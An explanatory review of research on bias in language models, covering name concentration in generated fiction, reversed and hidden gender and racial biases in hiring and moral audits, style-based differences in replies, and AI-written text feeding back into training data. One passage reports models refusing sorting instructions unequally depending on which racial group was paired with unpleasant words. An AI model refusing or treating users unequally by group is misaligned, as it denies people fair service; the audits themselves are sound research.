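Names are easier to count than ideas. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* covers 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. Its measure is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a first name:

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) ÷ [N(N − 1)]

where cᵢ is the number of characters with a particular name and N is the number of named characters. With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%. A model that drew from only 14 names, all equally often, would score about the same. Elara and Elias were among the favourites, though the preferred names varied by model and language.

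Banning a list of names didn't solve the problem, because the models repeated other names instead and produced more names that no real person seems to have. Combining Verbalized Sampling with a penalty for names that had already appeared often cut the chance of a match to 0.4%. Turning on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

The study compares the models' names with civil registers to see whether they are real, but it doesn't calculate the same concentration for human fiction, so the 7.3% is another measure of skew without a matched baseline. Human authors probably don't come close to it, since the models' most common names are far rarer in human text.

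The cause is less certain. The paper points to preference tuning and raters' typicality bias, but it also cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. That model uses the name far more often than published fiction does, but it may only be reproducing how often the name appears in the stories it was tuned on.

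## Audits that find hidden or reversed bias

Developers train assistants to avoid stereotypes, and some audits find that the finished models are biased in the opposite direction. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that every stage of training amplifies what is typical in the data. Other audits find that a model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly but still reproduce it in a task that tests for it indirectly.

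### Reversed gender stereotypes

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, ran seven experiments on OpenAI's models. The first three gave the same task to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a schoolchild, with spelling mistakes. One sentence in each pair fitted a stereotype about girls, such as wanting to be a nurse, and the other a stereotype about boys, such as wanting to be a firefighter. Three pairs stated the child's gender, as a check. The researchers asked each model ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender.

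The models gave girls nearly all the girls' sentences, but also many of the boys' sentences. The table shows the average distance from the stereotypical answer, where 0 means the model always followed the stereotype and 1 means it never did.

| Model | Girls' sentences | Boys' sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

GPT-3.5 described the future firefighter as a girl all ten times. It also described a girl nine times out of ten for a child who had drawn a self-portrait of "a boy". When the researchers asked why, its answers cited diversity in five of those nine cases.

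Fulgu and Capraro suggest that developers have worked harder to put women in male roles than to put men in female ones. The scores also fit a simpler explanation, that a model tends to attribute sentences to girls whatever they are about. Its answers would then appear to match stereotypes about girls and contradict those about boys. The reversal was incomplete and seemed to be fading, since GPT-4o attributed about three-quarters of the sentences stereotypical of boys to boys, including the firefighter sentence every time.

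In the other four experiments, the researchers asked GPT-4 moral questions. In two of them, it rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Harassing a woman scored 1 in all 50 attempts, while harassing a man averaged 3.3 and sacrificing one person 3.6. Abusing a woman also scored 1, compared with 4.2 for abusing a man, but the gender difference for torture was small and not statistically significant. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank these acts by severity, the victim's gender made no difference. The last experiment used a more detailed scenario in which a bomb expert could stop an explosion only by using violence against an innocent person. GPT-4's average rating was 6.4 when a woman used violence against a man and 1.75 when a man used it against a woman.

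In these moral judgements, GPT-4 seems to have amplified a human bias rather than simply reversed one. Fulgu and Capraro cite research on self-driving cars in which people slightly preferred sacrificing men to sacrificing women. They also cite an experiment in which the gender of the person doing the harm didn't affect people's judgements, so in that case GPT-4 introduced a bias. They blame post-training because the gap was widest for the kinds of violence most central to debates about women's rights. This is an inference, since they didn't test a base model.

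### Résumés under different names

Audits of hiring decisions are closer to a use that affects people. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned work experience, education, skills and names, so any systematic difference between groups had to come from the names.

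Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. These differences are small on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

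An audit of race alone would have missed most of this bias. Black candidates overall scored only 0.07 points below white candidates, because Black women scored higher than white women and Black men scored lower than white men. The published study added four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to the researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models favoured women and most marked down Black men.

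In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a newer audit with a human baseline, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of a field experiment in which large US employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names. They showed 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked for a yes or no on each. Each model received 24,024 pairs for race and twice as many for gender.

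GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points, a little more than the employers did. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear preference by race or gender.

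Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations and think changes in post-training are the likely cause. The evidence for the newer models' bias is fairly strong, since it appears in models from eight companies. The evidence for the earlier bias is weaker because it comes from one model, which favoured men here but women in the study by An and colleagues. The two studies formatted the résumés differently, and one used scores while the other used yes-or-no answers. Such differences may be enough to reverse a small bias. The race results pool men and women, so they can't show whether Black men are still at a disadvantage.

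Some hiring audits find the older pattern of bias against disadvantaged groups. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which some language models, used to retrieve the résumés closest to a job description, discriminated significantly by race and gender, especially against Black men. In *FAIRE* (2025), racial gaps varied by model and were clearest on subjective criteria such as cultural fit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B scored the original résumé higher, on average, than the versions for every racial group, a result that neither follows a stereotype nor reverses one.

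### Stereotypes in indirect tasks

Asking a model directly about race can give a misleading picture of its bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave texts in African American English and standard American English to models such as GPT-2 and GPT-4, then asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with traits more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that experiments had recorded in people. They also suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of the dialect and were more likely to convict them of crimes or sentence them to death. The associations were more positive when the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human preferences hides racism without removing it.

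The comparison with people is imperfect because the human studies asked about African Americans as a group, not about speakers of particular texts. A closer comparison would measure people's and models' attitudes to the same dialect, as *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) does for a way of speaking used in Dutch cities. The models originally tested are old, but *Aligning to What?* later found that post-training changed this covert bias very little in Llama 3 and Mistral.

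Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split for a much wider range of stereotypes. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces with two keys, and usually respond faster when a stereotypical pair shares a key. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group names after each. In one reply, GPT-4 put "boy" after five of seven science words and "girl" after five of seven humanities words. The score is

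5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

on a scale where 1 is completely stereotypical, 0 is balanced and −1 is completely reversed. Bai and colleagues write that GPT-4 was "250% more likely" to link science with boys, but five against two is 2.5 times as likely, or 150% more.

One study tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". The bias was reversed for sexual orientation, with more positive associations for gay people. The researchers warn against comparing these scores with people's reaction times, so the study does not show that the models amplify human bias.

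### Before and after post-training

The word association test can show amplification if the baseline is the base model. Sun, Mao and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind* (2025), using stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative traits. In direct prompts, they asked the model how much it agreed with a stereotype. In indirect prompts, they asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

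| Task | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question: answers that agree with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Word association: stereotypical matches | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training therefore reduced the overt bias but increased the hidden bias by 27 points. The first row is less informative than it looks, because a base model isn't trained to answer questions, and 49.6% is close to what random answers might give. The researchers also always took the model's most likely answer, so a modest change in its probabilities could have produced much of the jump in the second row.

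A bigger problem is that the indirect prompts may not have measured racial bias at all. "Black" and "white" are also colours, and many negative English phrases use "black". When the prompt made clear that it meant colours, the tuned model scored 93.6%, almost the same as before. When the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%. A neutral score is 50%, so the model that had looked heavily biased against Black people now looked slightly biased in their favour.

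Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model interprets the ambiguous words as colours, so its safeguards don't activate. To test this, they shifted the internal activity of a smaller Llama model towards the racial meaning, and stereotypical matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This is good evidence that the safeguards depend on whether a model detects that race is involved, but weaker evidence of deep racial prejudice, because part of the original score probably reflects associations with the colours themselves.

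### Reasoning and hidden associations

Models that write out their reasoning can be tested in a way that is closer to measuring reaction times. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens that five models used before answering. One prompt told the model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and another told it to do the reverse. The ten tests also covered race, age and illness, as well as pairs with no social content, such as flowers and insects. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in November 2026.

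o3-mini used an average of 53% more reasoning tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. Its effects were moderate to large in nine of the ten tests, at 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight tests, and gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B mostly followed the same pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens for the stereotypical pairing in every test of race and gender.

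Lee and Lai infer that most of these models use more computation to process counter-stereotypical information. This fits the argument about typical data fairly well, especially since the effect also appeared with flowers and insects. But a longer chain of reasoning is not itself a biased answer, and a model may use the extra tokens to check an instruction that looks like a mistake.

The refusals came closer to unequal treatment. Nearly all occurred in the race tests, where the instructions always paired one group with unpleasant words. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when that group was white, and 84% of Claude's came when it was Black. Claude's reasoning discussed bias in 88% of cases and often named the Implicit Association Test, so its results may not apply to ordinary requests.

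Reasoning can also change the answers themselves. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word association test for fifteen stereotypes. Turning on reasoning cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13 and its non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, though the two may differ in other ways. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed.

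In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but usually appears with bad things. Reasoning didn't reduce these associations. This suggests that reasoning doesn't correct statistical patterns in general, and may work on stereotypes because it lets the model apply what it learned about social groups in post-training. If so, the amplification that disappeared when Liu and colleagues' models reasoned about opinions might have had a different cause.

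### Replies to different ways of writing

A model can also treat users unequally without mentioning a group. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other was more direct. They sent both versions to GPT-4 and to open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

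Prompts with features associated with women generally got replies in plainer language, with shorter words and a less formal style. The effects were clearest for emails and job applications. According to the abstract, these replies were also shorter, but word count differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails. The replies did not differ in politeness, even though the prompts differed greatly.

One possible explanation for the gap between the two versions is that the models copied the user's style. Van Koevering and Field found that a prompt's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of replies, and usually much less. But that figure covers variation among all replies, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from copying. Some rewrites may also have changed the request. One began "Let's compose an email together", and the reply offered to help and suggested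 a basic structure before giving a draft. However, human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts kept the original task.

The researchers suggest that models may use writing style as a stand-in for gender, partly because a small Llama model stored information about names and style in nearly the same places. *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026) reports that adding a man's or woman's name had virtually no effect on the replies, which gives this explanation less support. If the models were reacting to gender, a name should have mattered too. It seems more likely that they responded to the style itself, which could still disadvantage women if they use that style more often.

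The harm is also uncertain. A plainer email may be better, and the evidence that these replies sound less competent comes from a preliminary test with an AI judge. There is no human baseline, such as drafts by human assistants who received the same requests, so this is evidence of a difference in service, not of amplification.

### Whether an implicit test predicts decisions

Psychologists have argued for decades about what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. Apsel and Jones describe a growing view that it reflects patterns in a person's surroundings more than private prejudice. If that view is right, a biased score from a language model would be unsurprising, and the practical question is whether the score helps predict the advice users get.

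Bai and colleagues offer the best evidence that a model's hidden bias shows up in its decisions. They asked models to write profiles of two people and then divide two tasks between them. GPT-4 tended to recommend the candidate with a white name for an executive job and the one with a Black name for a secretarial job. It also tended to choose Ben over Julia to lead a workshop on management. Across GPT-4's replies, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high for each one-point rise in the association score.

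That link may be partly a product of the method. To calculate it, the researchers put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4 had already written its word associations when it made the decision. A model that has just paired Ben with "management" may continue the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the association test, which limits how far the result applies to real use.

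Results from medical scenarios are more confusing. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, ran both tests on ten models and found that 66% of valid decisions followed the stereotype. Their abstract reports that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. But the odds ratios for DeepSeek's model were far below 1 (0.055 for gender and 0.166 for race), so discriminatory choices became less likely as the association score rose. The researchers suggest that obvious bias triggers safeguards while subtle bias gets past them. Reversed coding of one variable could also produce these figures.

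Across topics, stronger stereotypical associations didn't predict more biased decisions. Associations about health insurance were as stereotypical as the scale allows, but ChatGPT-4o's decisions about insured and uninsured patients were slightly biased in the opposite direction. Religion had weak associations but the most biased decisions of the six categories.

Bias also depends on the form of the decision. GPT-4 was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, and its answer was yes 91% of the time when they asked whether a female student should study science. This may be why a model can favour Black applicants in yes-or-no screening but white applicants when dividing two jobs between two people. Both kinds of request are realistic, so an implicit test seems useful for finding topics that need a closer look, but an employer or hospital would learn more by testing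 the decision it plans to automate.

### What standard bias tests leave out

Developers can report excellent results on the usual benchmarks for a model that fails these audits. Bai and colleagues ran three such benchmarks on GPT-4 before their own tests. When a BBQ question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. Its open-ended texts about different groups were similar in sentiment and emotion, and its answers to 70 yes-or-no decision questions hardly varied with the person described.

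These benchmarks measure whether a model states a stereotype, writes about groups in a different tone, or treats one described person differently from another. They don't cover choices between two people or replies to users who write in different styles. A test that reports race and gender separately can also miss a penalty that falls only on Black men. The scores are even less informative for 2026 models, since models that had nearly solved BBQ still wrote harmful stereotypes in Le Jeune and colleagues' audit. A near-perfect score in a developer's report mostly shows that the model handles that kind of question well.

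### What a reversal implies about the training data

The newer résumé results are strong evidence that a model need not reproduce the bias in its training data. Most of the models favour Black names, although they learned from text written in a society where employers favour white ones. Post-training is the most plausible reason, since developers have a motive to reward answers that avoid the familiar stereotype. The claim that feedback rewards conformity is therefore too general. It may hold for style and for biases that nobody has targeted, which would fit the findings that reward models are biased in mixed directions and that female animals are scarce in stories.

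Post-training can reverse the overall gender skew in a model's outputs and still leave its job stereotypes in place. Suppose a base model makes 30% of doctors and 90% of nurses women, and post-training rewards female characters equally in every job. Under the formula for RLHF, this multiplies the odds of "she" by the same number in every job. If that number is 4, women become 63% of doctors and 97% of nurses. An auditor who looked only at doctors would report a reversal, and one who looked only at nurses would report amplification. But the odds that a nurse is a woman are 21 times the odds for a doctor, both before and after post-training. OLMo 3 behaved roughly this way, with more women overall but a ranking of jobs that stayed stereotypical.

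Post-training may also act only on the prompts it covers. The tuned Llama model avoided the stereotype when prompts used racial names but followed the usual association when they used "black" and "white". Even a correction that works can be shallow. Liu and colleagues undid much of a correction for political bias by halving the weight changes from the last training stage. Outsiders can't run that check on most commercial assistants, because the companies don't release the weights.

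## Whether the loop closes through people and the web

In the retraining experiments, researchers trained each model directly on the previous model's output. Outside the laboratory, the loop closes only if people pick up a model's bias in their own judgements, ratings or writing, or if a lot of the model's output reaches the web. A developer must then train on the result. There is fairly good evidence that people pick up bias from models and that the web now holds a lot of model output, but much less that this has made later models more biased.

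### People who learn a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether the loop closes through people in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of each person's 100 groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The figure fell as participants gained experience, from 57% in the first quarter of the trials to 52% in the rest.

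The researchers then trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers. On 300 new groups of faces, again evenly divided, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time, amplifying the bias in its training labels by 12 points. The cause is much the same as with the blurred photographs of doctors: participants were right only 63% of the time, so their answers gave the classifier little to learn from. When the researchers used correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", the classifier answered "more sad" every time.

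Another 50 people judged 150 groups of faces alone and then 300 more alongside the classifier. In each of the 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their mind. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for those faces, shifted toward "more sad" over these trials. They answered "more sad" 50% of the time when working alone, 51% in the first block with the classifier, and 61% in the last.

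In the control chain, which had only people, 50 participants took the classifier's place. They studied 100 of the original answers and then each judged ten new groups of faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, about the same as the people they had learned from. Another 50 people then saw these answers while making their own judgements, and their bias didn't grow.

The answers from people were less biased than the classifier's, and participants also knew whether they were dealing with a person or a machine. To separate these effects, Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups of 50 with false labels:

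| Source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their mind after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Classifier | Another person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Another person | 11% | 0.9 |

Whether participants changed their minds depended more on the label than on the real source, but the source had more effect on how much bias they learned. In the last block, people who had seen the classifier's answers, correctly labeled, were at 61%, still below the classifier's 65%. So in this experiment the classifier amplified the bias, and people learned much of the amplified bias.

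The researchers didn't train a second classifier on the final participants' answers, so the loop stopped there. Such a classifier might well have been more biased than the first, but people became less biased with practice when they worked alone, which could slow a real loop. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

People can learn accuracy from a machine as well as bias. In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points over 30 trials. In a follow-up with five blocks of trials, the effect was about 5 points, a fifth of the algorithm's bias. An accurate algorithm cut participants' average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although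 the two effects were the same size.

A third experiment, with 100 participants, used pictures from Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men, while men of all races hold 44% of these jobs in the US. Participants saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man in 32% of trials before viewing the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%.

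The pictures clearly influenced people's choices, but it is hard to tell how much they distorted people's beliefs. Someone who thinks white men hold 30% of these jobs, more than any other group, could reasonably choose the white man every time, so the share of choices is not an estimate of the share of the workforce.

### Errors that outlast the model

People can keep a model's bias after they stop using the model, which could give the bias more ways to reach new data. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether this happens in three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis. Some participants had help from an AI system that made systematic errors. When they later did the task without it, they kept making the same errors.

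*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later study of the same effect, explains that the diagnostic criteria were clear, that people could do the task well on their own, and that the AI's errors were noticeable. So participants inherited errors they could easily have avoided. The later study found that warning people about AI error reduced the effect. It also describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to invented tasks.

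These results show that people can take on a bias they didn't have before, which is different from amplification. The results still matter for the loop, because a hospital or company may train a new system on decisions its staff made after working with the old one.

The loop could plausibly close through hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment cited in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions. But the bias recruiters would absorb depends on the model. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, most of the newer models favoured Black names, so recruiters who followed their advice would pass on the reverse of the bias in older hiring records.

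The same mechanism could affect the people whose comparisons train reward models. Suppose that raters originally choose "he" and "she" equally often for a doctor, and that exposure to AI text moves them to 58% "he". If the base model uses "he" 70% of the time and β = 1, the tuned model's share of "he" rises from 70% to 76%. The raters' eight-point shift is close to the difference between the first participants and the last block in the experiment with faces. But that experiment involved hundreds of judgements of one kind in quick succession, and it didn't test whether professional raters change in the same way.

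Model output can also enter human data without changing anyone's opinions, because anyone who collects comparisons or demonstrations online may receive answers that a model wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected this had happened in their survey about time.

### Writing with AI suggestions

A writing assistant can affect future training data more directly, because its words become part of what people publish. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran a controlled experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

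The researchers measured how alike the texts were by comparing embeddings of Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts also became more alike within each country, but by less.

The convergence was somewhat lopsided. When only the Indian writers had suggestions, their texts moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing. When only the Americans had them, their texts moved 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing. The Indian writers' shift from their unassisted style is the kind of change we would expect from the argument about typical data, since the suggestions moved them towards the style that is probably more common in English training text.

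A classifier guessing each writer's country gives similar evidence. Its accuracy fell from 91% on unassisted texts to 84% on assisted ones. On the leave requests, which mention no dishes or festivals that would reveal the country, it fell from 83% to 60%. Grammar correction probably doesn't explain the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

Some of the content changed. Without suggestions, participants who wrote about Diwali mentioned worship of the goddess Laxmi and earthen lamps. Assisted texts more often described sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The model's opening suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the unassisted Indian writers chose sushi, but it appeared in three assisted texts.

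The evidence on what people chose to write about is otherwise weak. Among Indian writers, 3 of 24 unassisted and 5 of 36 assisted ones chose Christmas as their festival, which is practically the same share. The similarity results are also less certain than they look, because the main test treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

GPT-4o wrote 53% of the characters in the assisted Indian texts and 42% in the American ones, so some convergence between the two groups was almost inevitable. The experiment didn't test whether people continued to write this way without suggestions. The loop could close even if they stopped, because the assisted texts themselves could end up online under a human name.

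### How much of the web models have written

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated the machine-written share of new websites. They sampled sites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, using the oldest saved copy of each page. They took the longest paragraph from each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and used Pangram v3, a commercial detector, to classify it as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated.

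By mid-2025, the Pangram detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. In the researchers' own comparison of four detectors, Pangram made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but they tested only 20 texts of each kind at each length. It is more reassuring that the estimated share was near zero before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for a model's.

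A developer who downloads the whole web gets a smaller share of AI-written text than one who downloads only new pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) examined English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In July 2026, 10% of all pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, compared with more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

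In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that a much higher share of pages, about 24%, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, also from Common Crawl. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The difference between 10% and 24% is surprising, because both teams used the open version of Pangram. Language can't explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Visokay's team left out pages with very little text and corrected for the detectors' errors, including missed AI text. Pew reported the pages the detector flagged. The correction could account for much of the gap, but it makes the higher figure depend on a statistical model. For now, the total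 is uncertain by a factor of about two.

Even the higher figure implies little compounding by itself. Under Taori and Hashimoto's bound, if 24% of the training data comes from models, the total amplification can't exceed about 1.3 times the error that a single round of training adds. At 35%, the limit is about 1.5 times. If the share kept growing by 8.1 points a year, it would reach half in late 2029, when the limit would be twice the single-round error. These limits are only a rough guide, because the bound assumes a fixed share, a page count is a poor measure of how much text each page contributes, and developers don't train on a random sample of the web.

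AI text is also concentrated in places that developers can avoid. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many links they receive from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group, which includes WordPress.org and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least-linked group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Pew found AI text on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026, but on only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

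### Whether the web has become less varied

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether online writing became more uniform as the share of AI text rose. They found that pages within a monthly sample were more similar in meaning, on average, in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). Pairs of AI pages had an average similarity of 0.070, 33% higher than the 0.053 for pairs of human pages.

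The result is correlational, and both figures are very low, so two random pages usually have little in common whoever wrote them. AI pages may be more alike because people use models more for certain subjects, such as marketing. A fairer test would compare human and AI pages on the same subject, as the experiment with Indian and American writers did. The monthly correlation is even weaker evidence, because the share of AI text rose over the whole period and would correlate with anything else that was rising.

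The researchers found no statistically significant loss of variety in style or drop in factual accuracy, but with only 33 monthly samples, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their measure of style was also crude, since it compared which three-character sequences appear in each page. However, AI text was much more cheerful, with an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, against 0.34 for human text.

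Pew counted features that language models are known to overuse. Between the start of 2023 and the start of 2026, em dashes became about twice as frequent and the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. The frequency of words such as "delve" more than doubled, from 12 to 26 per 10,000.

Those words are weaker evidence of model output than they seem. Most of the increase occurred in the first half of 2023, when their frequency rose from 12 to 21 but the flagged share of .com pages rose by only about one percentage point. For the additional AI pages alone to cause that increase, about one in twelve of their words would have to come from Pew's list. Unless the detector missed many AI pages, changes in the sample or in people's own writing must explain much of the increase.

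None of these three web studies measured stereotypes, and a larger share of AI text wouldn't necessarily make the web more stereotyped. Suppose people write "he" for 70% of doctors and models write 24% of the text. If models write "he" 90% of the time, the share across the web rises to 75%. If post-training has reversed the models' bias and they write "he" 30% of the time, the share falls to 60%. Statistical bias seems more likely than social bias to build up this way, because different companies' models share many habits of style and developers have less reason to correct them.

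### What weakens and what strengthens the loop

Developers can keep model output out of a web corpus in several ways, such as filtering it with a detector. If 24% of the pages are AI text, a filter that removes 90% of those pages and 1% of the human-written ones leaves a corpus that is about 3% AI text.

Such a filter may be much less effective outside English. Visokay and colleagues tested Binoculars, an open detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. It detected only 15% of the AI text in their multilingual benchmark. At that rate, a corpus with 24% AI text would still contain about 21% after filtering. Such a filter could also remove the most predictable human writing, which would slightly reduce the dominance of typical text.

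A developer can instead use an archive from before late 2022, when there was very little AI text online. This protects against the loop but not against bias, since older text preserves the stereotypes of its time. The archive also has nothing about later events, so a developer will probably want to add newer pages. The mix still helps, because the old text keeps the human share of the data from shrinking as the web changes.

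Developers can weaken the loop by selecting synthetic data to offset a known skew, for example by generating as many biographies of female surgeons as of male ones. But selecting for familiarity instead of balance can strengthen the loop, as Ferbach and colleagues' theory implies.

Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining more than post-training, which mostly uses newly generated data or feedback from an environment. That is reasonable for scraped text, but if a model writes the new data, the loop can be shorter, because the teacher model's habits reach the student without anyone publishing the text. The practice is common enough that a textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), has sections on generating training data with models, curating it, and the risks of model collapse and bias amplification.

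Models also replace people as judges, as GPT-4 did for one of the preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues used. If a judge gives higher scores to answers like its own, training on those scores makes such answers more common, and the next judge may be a model trained on them. Human raters would bring in at least some preferences from outside the loop. However, a developer can give a model judge explicit instructions about stereotypes and check thousands of its decisions, so replacing people with models doesn't necessarily increase social bias.

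### Following bias across commercial models

The most direct evidence would come from a study that measured one bias in several successive commercial models and linked its growth to reused output. Existing audits provide part of this evidence by comparing older and newer models, and they don't show steady growth. The hiring preferences in Gao and colleagues' audit mostly reversed, and the river metaphor in Schaeffer and colleagues' re-analysis became somewhat less common.

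These comparisons are weak evidence against a loop, because companies change their models' post-training, data and size at the same time. A loop could be increasing a bias while post-training reduces it by more. The audits also don't trace any change to reused output, which would require access to the companies' training data.

Dolezal and colleagues say it is an open question whether training on model output causes damage only when a model learns from its own predecessors, or also when it learns from many different models. A mixture might limit amplification if the models' biases point in different directions. It would help less with biases that the models share, such as their preference for the river metaphor.

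Researchers could test the link using two successive training corpora from an open model family. After marking the AI text in the newer corpus, they could train one model on each corpus and a third on the newer corpus with its AI text replaced by human text on the same subjects. If the model trained on the unaltered newer corpus were more biased than the other two, reused output would be a likely cause. The main difficulty is the cost of training large models several times, though smaller ones would give a first indication.

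### The EU rule on feedback loops

The EU AI Act already addresses one form of the problem. Its *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design certain high-risk systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence input for future operations, and to take measures against any such feedback loops.

The duty covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market or into service. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring assistant biased against a demographic group. If its owner retrains it on its own output, the bias may grow. If recruiters followed its advice, their decisions could carry the same bias back into the system, so a careful developer would need to check the records of those decisions too.

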